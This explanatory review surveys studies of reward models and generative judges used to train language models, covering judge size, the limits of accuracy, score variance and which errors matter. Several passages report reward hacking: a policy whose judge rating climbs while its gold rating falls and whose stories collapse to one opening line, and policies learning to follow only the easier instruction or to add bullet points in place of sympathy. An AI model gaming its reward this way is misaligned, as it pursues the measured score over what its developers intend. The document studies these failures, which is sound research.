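Raychev and colleagues did train policies, in an October 2026 study of generative reward models. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on short stories posted to Reddit. It labelled about 22,000 pairs of these stories, which the team used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the team updated the policy with DPO. The gold model then compared stories from different runs and stages to produce Elo ratings.

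When judges answered immediately, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion, so the gains continued even when the judge was much larger than the policy. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained by the largest of these judges would win about 79% of comparisons with the one trained by the smallest. When judges reasoned first, the policy peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. That difference implies winning only about 58% of comparisons, and with one run at each size it could easily be due to chance.

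Across 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judging style, doubling the judge's size was associated with about 136 more Elo points when the judge gave immediate verdicts and 116 when it reasoned first. Doubling the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. These figures come from a small set of runs and are not reliable forecasts. But larger versions of CodeScaler and POLAR also trained better policies, so this study is not the only evidence that size generally helps.

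In the same experiments, accuracy could be a poor predictor of how good a policy a judge would train. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges at every size, when tested on pairs of stories written by people. Yet the immediate judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even within one reasoning judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

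One run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge shows overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.)

These results don't establish that reasoning makes judges worse for training. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and the gold model gives immediate verdicts, so it may share preferences with the judges that do the same. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred those from runs with immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The ratings also miss faults that a reader would notice at once. At the highest-rated point of one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

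### Benchmark scores and two uses of a reward model

Malik and colleagues tested whether a high score on RewardBench 2 leads to better results. For best-of-N, the Tulu 3 8B SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Factuality predicted the results best of the benchmark's six domains.

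The team chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice among them mattered less. Including reward models of widely varying quality also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Among the 17 reward models later used for reinforcement learning, the correlation between the benchmark and best-of-16 is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three worst, which the team deliberately trained on flipped labels. The benchmark separates bad reward models from good ones more reliably than it ranks the good ones.

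Each of the 17 reinforcement learning runs started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT policy and used a different reward model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3. The table shows eight of the runs. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the last column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
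|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
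| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, had correct labels and were trained on the kind of prompts used in reinforcement learning. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but every policy trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The DPO version scored in the same range, so the policy or its training prompts may be the limiting factor. If so, better reward models might help only in a longer or more demanding training run.

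The reward models built on Llama Instruct did much worse. The one with the highest benchmark score of all 17 was also the best at picking from 16 answers, yet it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. A Tulu reward model trained on the same two datasets raised it by 6.3. Since the two families share a base model, the difference that hurt the Llama Instruct models arose in later training. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for drift and found the same gap. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did worse, though by less. The team recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

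All 17 reward models had about 8 billion parameters, so these runs give no evidence about size.

### Why the spread of scores matters

A theoretical result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why best-of-N and reinforcement learning benefit from different qualities in a reward model. Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

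Suppose there are four answers that a policy often writes to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, from worst to best. Another scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, which puts the middle two in the wrong order. In best-of-N, the first model always picks the best answer available. In reinforcement learning, each answer's influence depends on how far its score is from the average. The first model's scores are so close together that the policy barely changes, while the second model's scores move it quickly towards the best answer.

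The paper measures this spread as the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. It proves that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance without adding any information, so comparing reward models by variance is meaningful only if their scores are on a common scale.

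To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but compressed its scores into a narrower range. On the policy's own answers, the sixth model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, while the other five had accuracies of 59% to 66% and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the sixth model raised the gold score more slowly than training with the other five. In the first two passes through the prompts, training with one of those five raised the gold score more than training on the gold score directly.

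After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is due in large part to the sixth model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because gains from the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

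High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in gold score. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model's scores can vary widely over one policy's answers but only slightly over another's. This may explain why the Llama reward models gave poor results with a Tulu policy.

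### Which mistakes do harm?

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some barely affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mistake has little effect if it concerns an answer the policy almost never writes. A mistake about a poor answer also has little effect if the answer still scores below the policy's average, because training will still make that answer less likely.

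Some errors in a reward model can help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre answer had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When the researchers trained on the true rewards, the policy quickly settled on the mediocre answer and took a long time to leave it. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The same problem can occur when a program checks the answers and assigns the rewards. A model that received half the reward for following either of two instructions sometimes learned to follow only the easier one, while a model rewarded only for following both learned to follow both.

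The team then used 13 reward models to train each of four small policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them did not exceed 0.4 either.

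A verdict can also be correct for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares a sympathetic answer and a clinical one to someone upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its reason is that the answer has bullet points. An accuracy test would count this verdict as correct, yet a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

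The team compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With the smaller judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but with the larger one its performance collapsed.

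The larger judge gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the smaller judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so some reasons counted as unsound may have been sound but different. The judges' developers also trained them differently, so one pair of runs can't establish the cause.

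Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B in two ways. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed almost the same, at 88.1%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 20% to 29%. When they also required sound reasons for the reward, accuracy rose to 92.0% and the share fell to 15%. They report that judges trained the second way also produced better policies.
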